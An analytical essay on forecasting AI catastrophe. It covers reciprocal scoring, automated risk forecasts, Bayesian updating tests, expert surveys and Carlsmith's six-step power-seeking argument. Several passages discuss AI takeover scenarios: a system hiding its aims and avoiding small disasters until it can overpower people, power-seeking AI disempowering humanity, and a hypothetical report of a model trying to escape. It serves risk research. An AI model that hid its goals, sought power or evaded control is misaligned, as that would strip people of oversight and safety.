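LEAP began three years after the XPT, when its panelists had already seen forecasters underestimate AI progress once, but the panelists underestimated it too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, panel member Todd (2026) compares the panel's forecasts with events so far and includes his own mistakes.

He predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, which made him more optimistic than most of the panel. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, well above the averages for experts, superforecasters and the public. AI reached 53% a year before that date. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters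 Think About the Future of AI Research*, a superforecaster who expected AI to score at least 60% on the test's hard problems by 2030 was in the most optimistic quarter of the group.

Forecasts about the use of AI were closer. Most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

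The most striking miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median respondent expected AI to solve an unsolved problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the Millennium problems, Navier–Stokes, with a computer-checked proof that AI agents had found. Even in the summer of 2026, the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium problem that year, according to Alexander (2026) in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

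According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly. This ranking is a reason to doubt a low p(doom) that rests on AI improving slowly, but not the low p(doom) of someone who expected rapid progress and thinks people will keep control of the resulting systems.

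### Whether short-range skill carries over

Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that a good record on elections shows any skill at forecasting AI catastrophe. In a 2022 article, the statistician and essayist Nassim Taleb and his colleagues objected more generally, calling superforecasting a "masquerade" because it relied on sports-like tournaments to assess extreme risks instead of using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare, very large events.

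Their complaint is about *fat-tailed* risks, for which one extreme case can outweigh all the others combined. Deaths in war are an example. A forecaster could be right about 99 small naval clashes, miss the war that kills hundreds of millions of people, and still have an excellent average Brier score, because the score gives the war no more weight than any of the clashes.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, answer that the tournaments never aimed to measure extreme risks. The intelligence agencies that paid for them wanted better answers to questions that would soon have an outcome. Experts chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance, since nobody can show skill on questions that are nearly impossible or trivially easy. On such questions, superforecasters are better than ordinary forecasters at raising the alarm. The paper roughly estimates that a superforecaster who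 warns of half of the events that happen will raise a false alarm in 16% of the other cases, compared with 31% for an ordinary forecaster.

Tetlock and colleagues also argue that Taleb can't avoid using probabilities. A precautionary approach needs some way to dismiss frivolous warnings, or anyone with a frightening enough story could block any technology, from genetically modified crops to the Large Hadron Collider. Deciding that a story is too far-fetched to act on means judging its probability, even if no one writes down a number. They ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised his estimate of the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

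This is a good argument for making such judgements explicit, but it doesn't show that anyone makes them well. On that question, the paper concedes most of Taleb's point. It says there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of superforecasting methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly it falls. It also says nobody has tested whether teams picked and trained with these methods can handle extreme risks, and human extinction is among the most extreme.

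Some carry-over is plausible because forecasting skill is real and fairly general. The best performers in the geopolitical tournaments mostly stayed ahead on new questions in later years, which luck wouldn't explain. Their methods included starting from how often similar things happen, revising often and distrusting neat theories, none of which is specific to foreign policy. If a reader knows only that one of two forecasters has a good record elsewhere, that is some reason to prefer that forecaster's estimate.

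Alexander calls AI a forecasting anomaly because techniques that succeed elsewhere seem to fail there. One possible reason is that forecasters who start from past frequencies tend to predict the status quo, which is usually right but was wrong about AI several years in a row.

People with good records on AI have a different weakness. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that they did well by taking steady trends in AI capability seriously, even when the implications sounded like science fiction. Nardo's example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a 2021 forecast. Its technical claims mostly came true, but its claims about politics and culture mostly didn't. Nardo thinks politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine how AI turns out.

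Anyone estimating p(doom) has to forecast how capable and controllable AI systems will become and what companies and governments will do about them. Superforecasters have the better record of predicting what governments do, and AI specialists have the better record of predicting the technology. Neither group has a record of predicting whether people can keep control of a system more capable than they are, though their p(doom)s probably depend most on that question.

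### Grading forecasters against each other

If the outcome will come too late or leave no one to see it, researchers can ask forecasters to predict the median answer of another group of skilled forecasters, and grade them against that median. Ezra Karger, Tetlock and colleagues proposed this method, called *reciprocal scoring*, in 2021, and the XPT used it for its long-run questions. Researchers can pay out rewards as soon as both groups have answered.

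The idea is that when two groups can't communicate, and each knows the other is skilled and trying hard, the best way to predict the other's answer is to work out the true one. Someone who carefully works out that a risk is 3% should expect equally careful people to get about 3%. Forecasters now have a reason to make an effort, where they might otherwise enter the first number that came to mind, knowing that nobody would ever check it.

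The method assumes that the other group is skilled and that its errors are unpredictable. A tournament participant might notice a danger that nearly everyone else has overlooked and think the risk is 30%. If she expects the other group's median to be 1%, she scores best by answering 1%. Two groups would also score well if they both settled on 5% because that is what people say about AI. Reciprocal scoring therefore can't reveal a mistake that everyone shares, and the forecasts of AI progress show that such mistakes happen.

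It also produces an answer closer to an adjusted estimate, like Hinton's 10–20%, than to a personal view, because a person who is good at this task will set aside her independent impression wherever she expects others to disagree. Researchers who want both kinds of estimate have to ask for each one separately.

### Early-warning questions

Another substitute is to ask about a near-term event that seems connected to the catastrophe. The XPT, for example, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the odds favoring the experts will be multiplied by nine. If he doesn't, they will be multiplied by 0.91/0.99, or about 0.92, which is a much smaller shift, so the question is useful mainly because of the small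 chance that he does. A question is most informative when the people who disagree give it very different probabilities, and forecasters can search for such questions.

A 2025 working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, connects a warning sign to a disaster more directly. The researchers asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Anyone can run the test to see whether AI has reached that level.

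But passing the test would confirm only that the condition holds. The claim that it multiplies the risk by five is a judgement, and checking it against outcomes will be slow, because even a risk of 1.5% a year means one epidemic every 67 years on average. Early-warning questions assume that forecasters are right about the link between the warning sign and the catastrophe, but someone could predict every benchmark result correctly and still be completely wrong about what the results mean for human survival.

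### A ladder of smaller losses

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), also uses events that people will be around to observe. It launched on 11 September 2026, and Harford calls it the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading AI models each produce a probability for every event, and the published figure is the median. At the launch, the models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, chooses what to read and submits a short rationale with its forecast. The process runs again every week.

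The highest level on the scale is a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The institute had asked LEAP's experts a similar question in May and June.

| Deadline | AI models, 10 September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

Harford gave the figure for 2050 as less than 5%, perhaps because the forecasts had changed by the time he looked. The individual models' figures ranged from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

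Below that are AI-related incidents of decreasing severity, including cyberattacks, epidemics and failures of AI systems to do what their developers intended. Harford describes the range as starting at the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. He sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and might learn something from them about larger ones. If the models give many small incidents a 20% chance and about 20% of them happen, that is evidence that the models are well calibrated on AI harms in particular, which geopolitical questions and mathematics benchmarks can't provide.

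Using the lower steps to judge the top one requires two assumptions. The first is that forecasters who are skilled on the lower steps are also skilled on the top one. There is now little doubt that AI models forecast ordinary events well. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by July they were statistically indistinguishable from skilled humans on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Wilson (2026) describes another contest in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, in which ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems by a margin that could easily have been chance, although four of the professionals beat every individual system. But Alexander points out that nobody yet knows how much this success declines on less ordinary questions, and AI forecasters underestimated AI progress, as the humans did. A model that underestimates AI progress may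 misjudge every step in the same direction.

The second assumption is that small and large losses come from the same process. Suppose incidents killing at least 1,000 people happened once every ten years, and incidents killing at least 100,000 happened once every 100 years. Each hundredfold rise in deaths would then make an incident ten times rarer. If the pattern continued, an incident killing at least a billion people would happen once every 10,000 years. Astronomers reason this way about asteroids, and the method is close to what Taleb recommends.

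Extrapolating from smaller disasters to extinction may work for some of the dangers from AI. An attacker who can use AI to cause a small epidemic might be able to cause a larger one, so the frequency of small epidemics is relevant. The link between some other losses and extinction is less clear. The project treats $220 billion in economic damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, but a wave of online fraud could cause that much damage without making human extinction any more likely.

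The pattern could fail completely for an AI takeover. A system that hid its aims until it could overpower people would have strong reason to avoid causing small disasters first, so the record of small disasters would look the same as if AI were safe. Small disasters could even reduce the risk of a larger one if they frightened governments into acting in time.

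## How estimates change over time

Watching how a p(doom) changes is one way to check it without knowing the outcome. If someone says 10% in January, 20% in March and 10% again in May, the sequence is evidence about how they form their beliefs.

### Expected future credence

A rational person's credence should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. Suppose she says 10% today but is sure she will say 20% next year, after seeing the next generation of models. If she trusts that later judgement, she should say 20% now.

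A forecaster can know which way her estimate will probably move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, which didn't exist when he wrote, will be "scary smart". If it is, her p(doom) will be 50%, and if it isn't, 10%. Her p(doom) today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. It will most likely rise by 8 percentage points, but there is a 20% chance that it will fall by 32, so the expected change is zero.

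The rule also limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. If someone at 1% thought it 60% likely that she would later be at 2%, those cases alone would bring her average future credence to 1.2%, more than her current 1%. In general, the chance that a credence will ever grow *x*-fold can't be more than 1/*x*. Carlsmith applies this to the philosopher David Thorstad, who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that estimate should give at most a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. So a sceptic who expects AI to become very impressive can't consistently plan to start worrying when it does.

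Carlsmith thinks his 2021 estimate of AI risk didn't match how worried he expected to be later. He put the chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would have built the relevant kind of powerful AI by then at 65%, which implies about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems exist. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% chance would justify, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. He compares himself to a recruit who knows in the abstract that war is terrible and is still shocked by the trenches.

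A more fearful later estimate isn't always a better one, though. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise it beforehand. The rule applies only if she expects her later self to know more and reason at least as well. Carlsmith calls this a judgement call, and in the case of AI he mostly trusts his future self.

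A sceptic can reasonably expect to become slightly more worried. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a boat is heading down a river that probably (80%) has a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so they estimate their chance of dying at 8%. Most likely no sign will appear, and their estimate will rise to 10%. Someone who thinks powerful AI is likely but probably safe is in the same position as powerful AI gets closer. But a passenger whose estimate jumps from 8% to 50% when no sign appears has either learned something else or had the wrong estimate before.

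If the earlier number was wrong, Carlsmith would rather people said "oops" than stayed close to it for the sake of consistency.

### The movement test

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, by the economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), turned the rule into a statistical test. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and *uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a credence of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. A rational person's average movement over many cases should equal the average fall in her uncertainty. She changes her mind because she is learning, and learning should on average make her more certain.

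The proof uses a single change in credence, from *p* to *q*. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)], which simplifies to (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*). The average value of *q* is *p* by the rule for future credences, so the average of the expression is zero.

For example, someone about to watch two coin tosses gives two heads a 25% chance. Half the time the first coin lands tails and her estimate drops to 0%, a movement of 0.25² = 0.0625. Otherwise it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 0.3125. The average movement is 0.1875, which equals her starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

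Now suppose that someone's p(doom) goes from 10% to 20%, back to 10%, up to 30% and back to 10%.

| Change | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start at 10% | – | 0.09 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 20% to 10% | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 10% to 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 30% to 10% | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The total movement is 0.10. A rational person who starts at 10% should expect a total movement of only 0.09 by the time they learn the truth, but this person has already exceeded that with no reduction in uncertainty.

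This is a reason for suspicion, but one such path doesn't prove an error, because the equality holds only on average. Perhaps a laboratory reported that a model had tried to escape and then found a fault in the test, and something similar happened again with a more serious report. The limits on how fast a credence can grow allow a rational person to follow this exact path with a probability of up to 1/2 × 8/9 × 1/3 × 7/9, or about 12%. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that, for someone who starts at 10%, a single path is enough to reject rational updating at the usual 5% level only if its movement exceeds 1.64. The person would have to go through the whole cycle 17 times. (They describe this cutoff as conservative.)

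Swings in an estimate are stronger evidence of inconsistency when the person can predict them. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that a consistent Bayesian should give a probability below 0.5% to their estimate moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Anyone who thinks "I'll probably feel one of two ways a few times a week" is therefore not updating consistently.

The test is more powerful with many people. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that their estimates moved about 20% more than they should have. Forecasters who moved too much on one question tended to do so on others, so excess movement seems to be a personal trait. Prices in a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount, after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

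Nobody seems to have run the test on p(doom)s. As a rule of thumb, Augenblick and Rabin want a total movement of at least 3, which would take 30 people like the one in the table. The cases must also be independent, which is harder to achieve because people who think about AI risk read the same news. If 30 of them raise their estimates after the same breakthrough, that is closer to one independent case than to 30. A general rise in p(doom) over a few years is therefore weak evidence of irrationality. Passing the test also wouldn't show that anyone's estimate is right, since a person who reasons consistently from a false picture of AI would pass too.

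The errors may go in both directions. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If that holds for p(doom), people will change their estimates too much after each alarming post and too little after a major result.

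### Why a number changes

A person's stated p(doom) can change because of new evidence, a different reading of the question, noise in the answer, or less time remaining before the question's deadline. Only a change caused by new evidence shows that the person has learned something about the danger.

When a question has a fixed deadline, a person's answer can fall over time even if their beliefs don't change. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance of catastrophe each year until 2050 should put the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at 21% in 2026 and 10% in 2040. When the question is about "the next ten years", the answer can rise instead. Someone who has always thought there is a 20% chance of catastrophe in 2035 and no risk in other years should have said 0% in 2020 and should say 20% in 2026.

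Changes in how people read the question are harder to notice. A researcher who saw the words "future AI advances" in 2016 might have thought of image recognition, and might now think of agents that write software and break into networks. She might also count permanent disempowerment as doom one time and forget about it the next. The people running a survey can't tell a change in reading from a change in belief unless they ask her how she read the question.

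Augenblick and Rabin show that random error adds, on average, twice its variance to the excess movement each time a person answers. Christiano said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, usually without any new evidence. These answers have a standard deviation of about 13 points, so each new answer would add about 0.036. After seven more answers, random error alone would add 0.25, as much movement as a rational person at 50% should expect from learning the truth completely. Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people can keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their answer depends on which considerations are prominent that day. If so, the average of several days' answers is probably a better guide to someone's view than the latest one.

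A *test-retest study*, in which researchers ask the same people the same question twice, could measure the noise. The gap should be long enough for people to forget their first answer but short enough that little happens in AI, perhaps two or three weeks. The wording, response format and calendar deadline would have to stay the same. Researchers should also start different people in different weeks, so that one news story doesn't affect everyone between their two answers. At the end, they should ask what each person had counted as doom and whether they had learned anything relevant. Among people who hadn't, the average squared difference between the two answers estimates the excess movement that noise adds at each step, and researchers could subtract it when they run the movement test.

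No study appears to have tracked how the same people's p(doom) changes over time. The available data come from surveys of different people in different years, a panel that answered a related question twice, and an audience polled before and after a talk.

### Trends in repeated surveys

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability that researchers gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Their forecast of when AI would overtake people changed much more. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061, and in 2022 the date was 2060. Grace and colleagues report that it then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, to 2047. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but this doesn't appear to have affected the answers much.

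ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a large revision isn't surprising. Oddly, though, forecasts for particular abilities changed little. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. Respondents seem to have changed their general impression of AI far more than their view of what it would be able to do when. This seems similar to Carlsmith's account of his own reaction to new models, which differed more from his gut expectations than from his explicit forecasts.

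The median forecast for powerful AI moved 13 years earlier, while the median probability of disaster stayed at 5%. These results are compatible because the question about long-run outcomes already assumes that such machines will arrive, so an earlier date should matter only if it leaves less time to prepare. The steady 5% could mean that researchers thought the lost time didn't matter, that other evidence reassured them, or that 5% is a default answer. Most of the researchers who answered in 2023 had not answered in 2016, so the medians can't show whether individuals changed their minds.

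LEAP does follow the same people. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, its researchers asked panelists how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's answers hardly changed. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

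So the upward shift was small compared with the movement in both directions. Some panelists may have interpreted the same events differently, but two answers per person are too few to show how much of the movement was noise. The scale also measures how much AI will matter, not whether its effects will be good, so a higher number doesn't imply a higher p(doom). In the same survey, 58% of experts and 70% of superforecasters expected AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive.

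In 2026, LEAP also asked when artificial general intelligence would arrive, defining it as an affordable commercial system that outperforms nearly all professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert thought it was as likely to be before 2050 as after, and for superforecasters the year was 2047. There are no earlier answers to compare these with, but they will be a useful baseline if the institute asks again.

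In the XPT, months of argument brought the experts' and superforecasters' median probabilities of extinction from AI only slightly closer together, and they ended at 3% and 0.38%. To be consistent, a superforecaster at 0.38% should have seen at most a 13% chance of ever reaching 3%, so it isn't surprising that most didn't. Consistency hardly restricts movement the other way. An expert at 3% could have thought it very likely that the arguments would bring her down to 0.38%, as long as she also saw a small chance of becoming nearly certain of extinction. Most experts evidently heard nothing that reassuring, and neither group treated the other's opinion as strong evidence.

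### Before and after a talk

Some people changed their views on AI risk after an evening event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about the danger of superintelligence. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The question was adapted from the AI Impacts survey, with the added assumption that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded".

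The median answer rose from the 40–60% bin to the 60–80% bin, a 20-point jump that is partly due to the width of the bins. The mean, calculated from the middle of each bin, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 moved up, 6 moved down and 54 stayed in the same bin.

| How much people had heard about AI risk | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
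| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The audience chose to attend a talk on a book with that title, so they weren't typical. Their average estimate before the talk was about 50%, far above the 16% that AI researchers gave in 2023, although the "unimpeded" condition probably accounts for some of the difference. The comparison also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people present. The speaker co-wrote the study, and people who have just listened to him may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll.

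Newcomers' estimates changed the most, as one would expect if the talk gave them arguments they hadn't heard. Newcomers may also have been the easiest to impress. A second survey a month later could help separate these explanations, because the effect of a good performance should fade faster than that of a good argument. The fall in the experts' estimates is based on only two people.

Under the rule for future credences, an audience member who expected to leave more worried, and who thought the extra worry would be justified, should have been more worried before she arrived. If she expected only to be swayed by a persuasive speaker, she was like the nervous flyer and should have discounted the change afterwards. The movement test can't distinguish between these cases. For a person who starts at exactly 50%, close to this audience's average, (2*p* − 1) is zero, so the test can't detect an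 error in the next change, however large the change is.

### Christiano in 2023 and 2026

Christiano's public statements record one person's views in more detail. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto that Geoffrey Hinton organises. He began by saying there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He said anyone who wanted to stop the AI systems after a takeover would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military. He found it hard to say what "high" meant, but put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes the true figure is lower because governments may slow development.

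A week later, in a podcast interview titled *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano put the risk of takeover in the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He said the risk would be significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three if they don't slow down. Christiano had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

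His 2023 estimate of a 22% chance of takeover and his later estimate of 50% rest on different conditions. The 22% had no calendar deadline and took account of efforts to prevent takeover, while the 50% covers three years and assumes that nobody slows down. His 2023 estimate of 50% without any efforts to prevent takeover is a closer comparison, though the condition isn't quite the same.

He now thinks that if developers don't slow down, superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, and the chance of takeover in that year is significantly more than 10%. If nearly all of the takeover risk comes from superintelligence, these numbers imply that he thinks its arrival under those conditions would lead to takeover more than about 30% of the time. That is compatible with both of his 2023 figures.

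The clearest change is in the timing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same picture in 2016. The evidence Christiano cites fits this reading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. These results are direct evidence of how fast AI is improving, but much weaker evidence about whether people will be able to control it.

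Even if Christiano's overall estimate has risen to 50%, the change alone wouldn't be suspicious. Someone whose estimate is 22% can give up to a 44% chance that it will later reach 50% without being inconsistent. His timing forecast will also be partly testable soon. If developers don't slow down and superintelligence hasn't arrived by November 2027, the odds will shift by a factor of about 1.5 from Christiano towards a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance of arriving by then. That would be modest evidence against his timing forecast, and almost no evidence about what happens when superintelligence does arrive.

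## Breaking the probability into steps

Most of the estimates so far are answers to a single question, but some people use *decomposition*, which means splitting the event into steps or scenarios and combining their probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) listed six conditions that would together produce one kind of catastrophe by 2070, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities to get his 5%. Decomposition can show where two people disagree, but the way someone splits the event can also change the answer.

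### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people. These are the "strategic systems" in the table.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Probability that all steps so far are true |
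|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategic systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
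| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave step 4 only 65% because he expected people to see smaller accidents first and to have strong reasons to respond. He gave step 5 only 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the loss of human control over the world.

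Each probability assumes that all the earlier steps are true, because the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second *given the first*. The 40% for step 5 is therefore the chance that AI disempowers humanity if AI systems have already caused $1 trillion of damage by seeking power. Suppose someone who otherwise agreed with Carlsmith answered step 5 with the overall chance of disempowerment, which is 5.4% on his figures. The product would drop to 0.7%, because that answer would count the first four steps twice.

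Small changes to the probabilities of the steps can greatly change their product. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points brings the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten points brings it to 1.8%. Two people who differ by 20 points on each of these steps could therefore reach results almost seven times apart. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the steps, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. He also wrote that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

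In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the six steps, so readers can't tell which ones he had reconsidered. Someone who now considers the first two steps certain and accepts his original figures for the rest would get an overall estimate of 9.9%.

Carlsmith's 5% covers only catastrophes that fit his six steps. It leaves out people using AI as a weapon, for example, and some disasters caused by power-seeking AI, such as one that begins when someone deploys a dangerous system by accident. Carlsmith said he would add a percentage point or two for the power-seeking disasters it leaves out.

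### What other people gave for the same steps

Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where Carlsmith worked, asked outside reviewers for their own probabilities. It later paid for superforecasters to answer the same questions through Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The superforecasters first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and made their final forecasts in May 2023 (Carlsmith 2023, *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*).

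The table compares their medians with the answers of three reviewers: Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*; Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance; and David Thorstad, the philosopher who put the risk at one in five million.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Product | Overall estimate given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% | 5% |
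| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps. Their medians imply a 42% chance that all three are true, twice his 21%. But if all three are true, Carlsmith gives a 25% chance of catastrophe, while the superforecasters' medians imply 0.5%. So the two sides mainly disagree about whether people can contain dangerous systems once there is a strong temptation to deploy them, which the overall estimates of 5% and 1% don't show.

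The steps also show that the coming decades may do little to settle the disagreement. People will be able to observe whether AI systems seek power and cause $1 trillion of damage. But Carlsmith's figures give this sequence a 14% chance and the superforecasters' medians give it 10%, so the outcome will provide little evidence for either side. The large difference is at step 5, and if that step happened, people would be unable to compare the forecasts.

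Step 6 is partly a question about values, since someone could think that a future run by AI systems might be good even if humans never chose it. Carlsmith thought this step was more a matter of ethics than of forecasting, and he saw less reason to defer to forecasters on it. If the superforecasters had accepted his 95% for this step, the product of their medians would have been 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

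Thorstad's estimate is tiny mostly because he gave 0.1% to step 3 and 0.5% to step 5. If he had used Carlsmith's 40% for both and kept his other answers, his estimate would have been 0.7%, about 32,000 times higher. A critic of his estimate would therefore do best to focus on those two answers.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and he was unsure how far to trust their numbers on long-range questions. But he accepted that he should move a little, since a high number from them would have made him more worried.

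### The multiple-stage fallacy

The superforecasters' overall estimate was five times the product of their medians, and Kokotajlo's was about one and a half times his product. Some people attribute such gaps to what Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone makes an event seem unlikely by splitting it into many steps.

One problem with this method is that people don't fully imagine the earlier steps coming true. Suppose a catastrophe requires three failures, each with a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 10% chance if it is easy. A forecaster who thinks "hard" and "easy" equally likely should give the first failure 50%. If that failure happens, control is probably hard, so she should then give the second 82%, and after two failures she should give the third 89%. Multiplying these gives a 36.5% chance of catastrophe. If she instead gives each failure 50%,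 ignoring what the earlier ones imply about the difficulty of control, she gets 12.5%.

People may also avoid probabilities close to 100% because such numbers sound overconfident. Someone who never gives a step more than 80% can't get an overall probability above about 26% from six steps, or about 11% from ten, whatever they believe about the danger.

A catastrophe can also happen without every step occurring, and multiplying the steps' probabilities leaves out those cases. Carlsmith accepts this and calls his result a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI. One of his reviewers, Eli Lifland, got 30% by multiplying his own answers but put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by any route at about 35–40%.

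Decomposition doesn't have to give a low number. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gives the steps in a three-step version of the argument 85%, 95% and 95%, and gets 77%. He suspects that even this is too low, partly because he may not have allowed enough for the fallacy in his quick estimates. Carlsmith gave the same three steps 65%, 35% and 20%. Correcting for a reluctance to use high numbers couldn't plausibly turn 20% into 95%, so most of this gap must come from what the two men think about AI.

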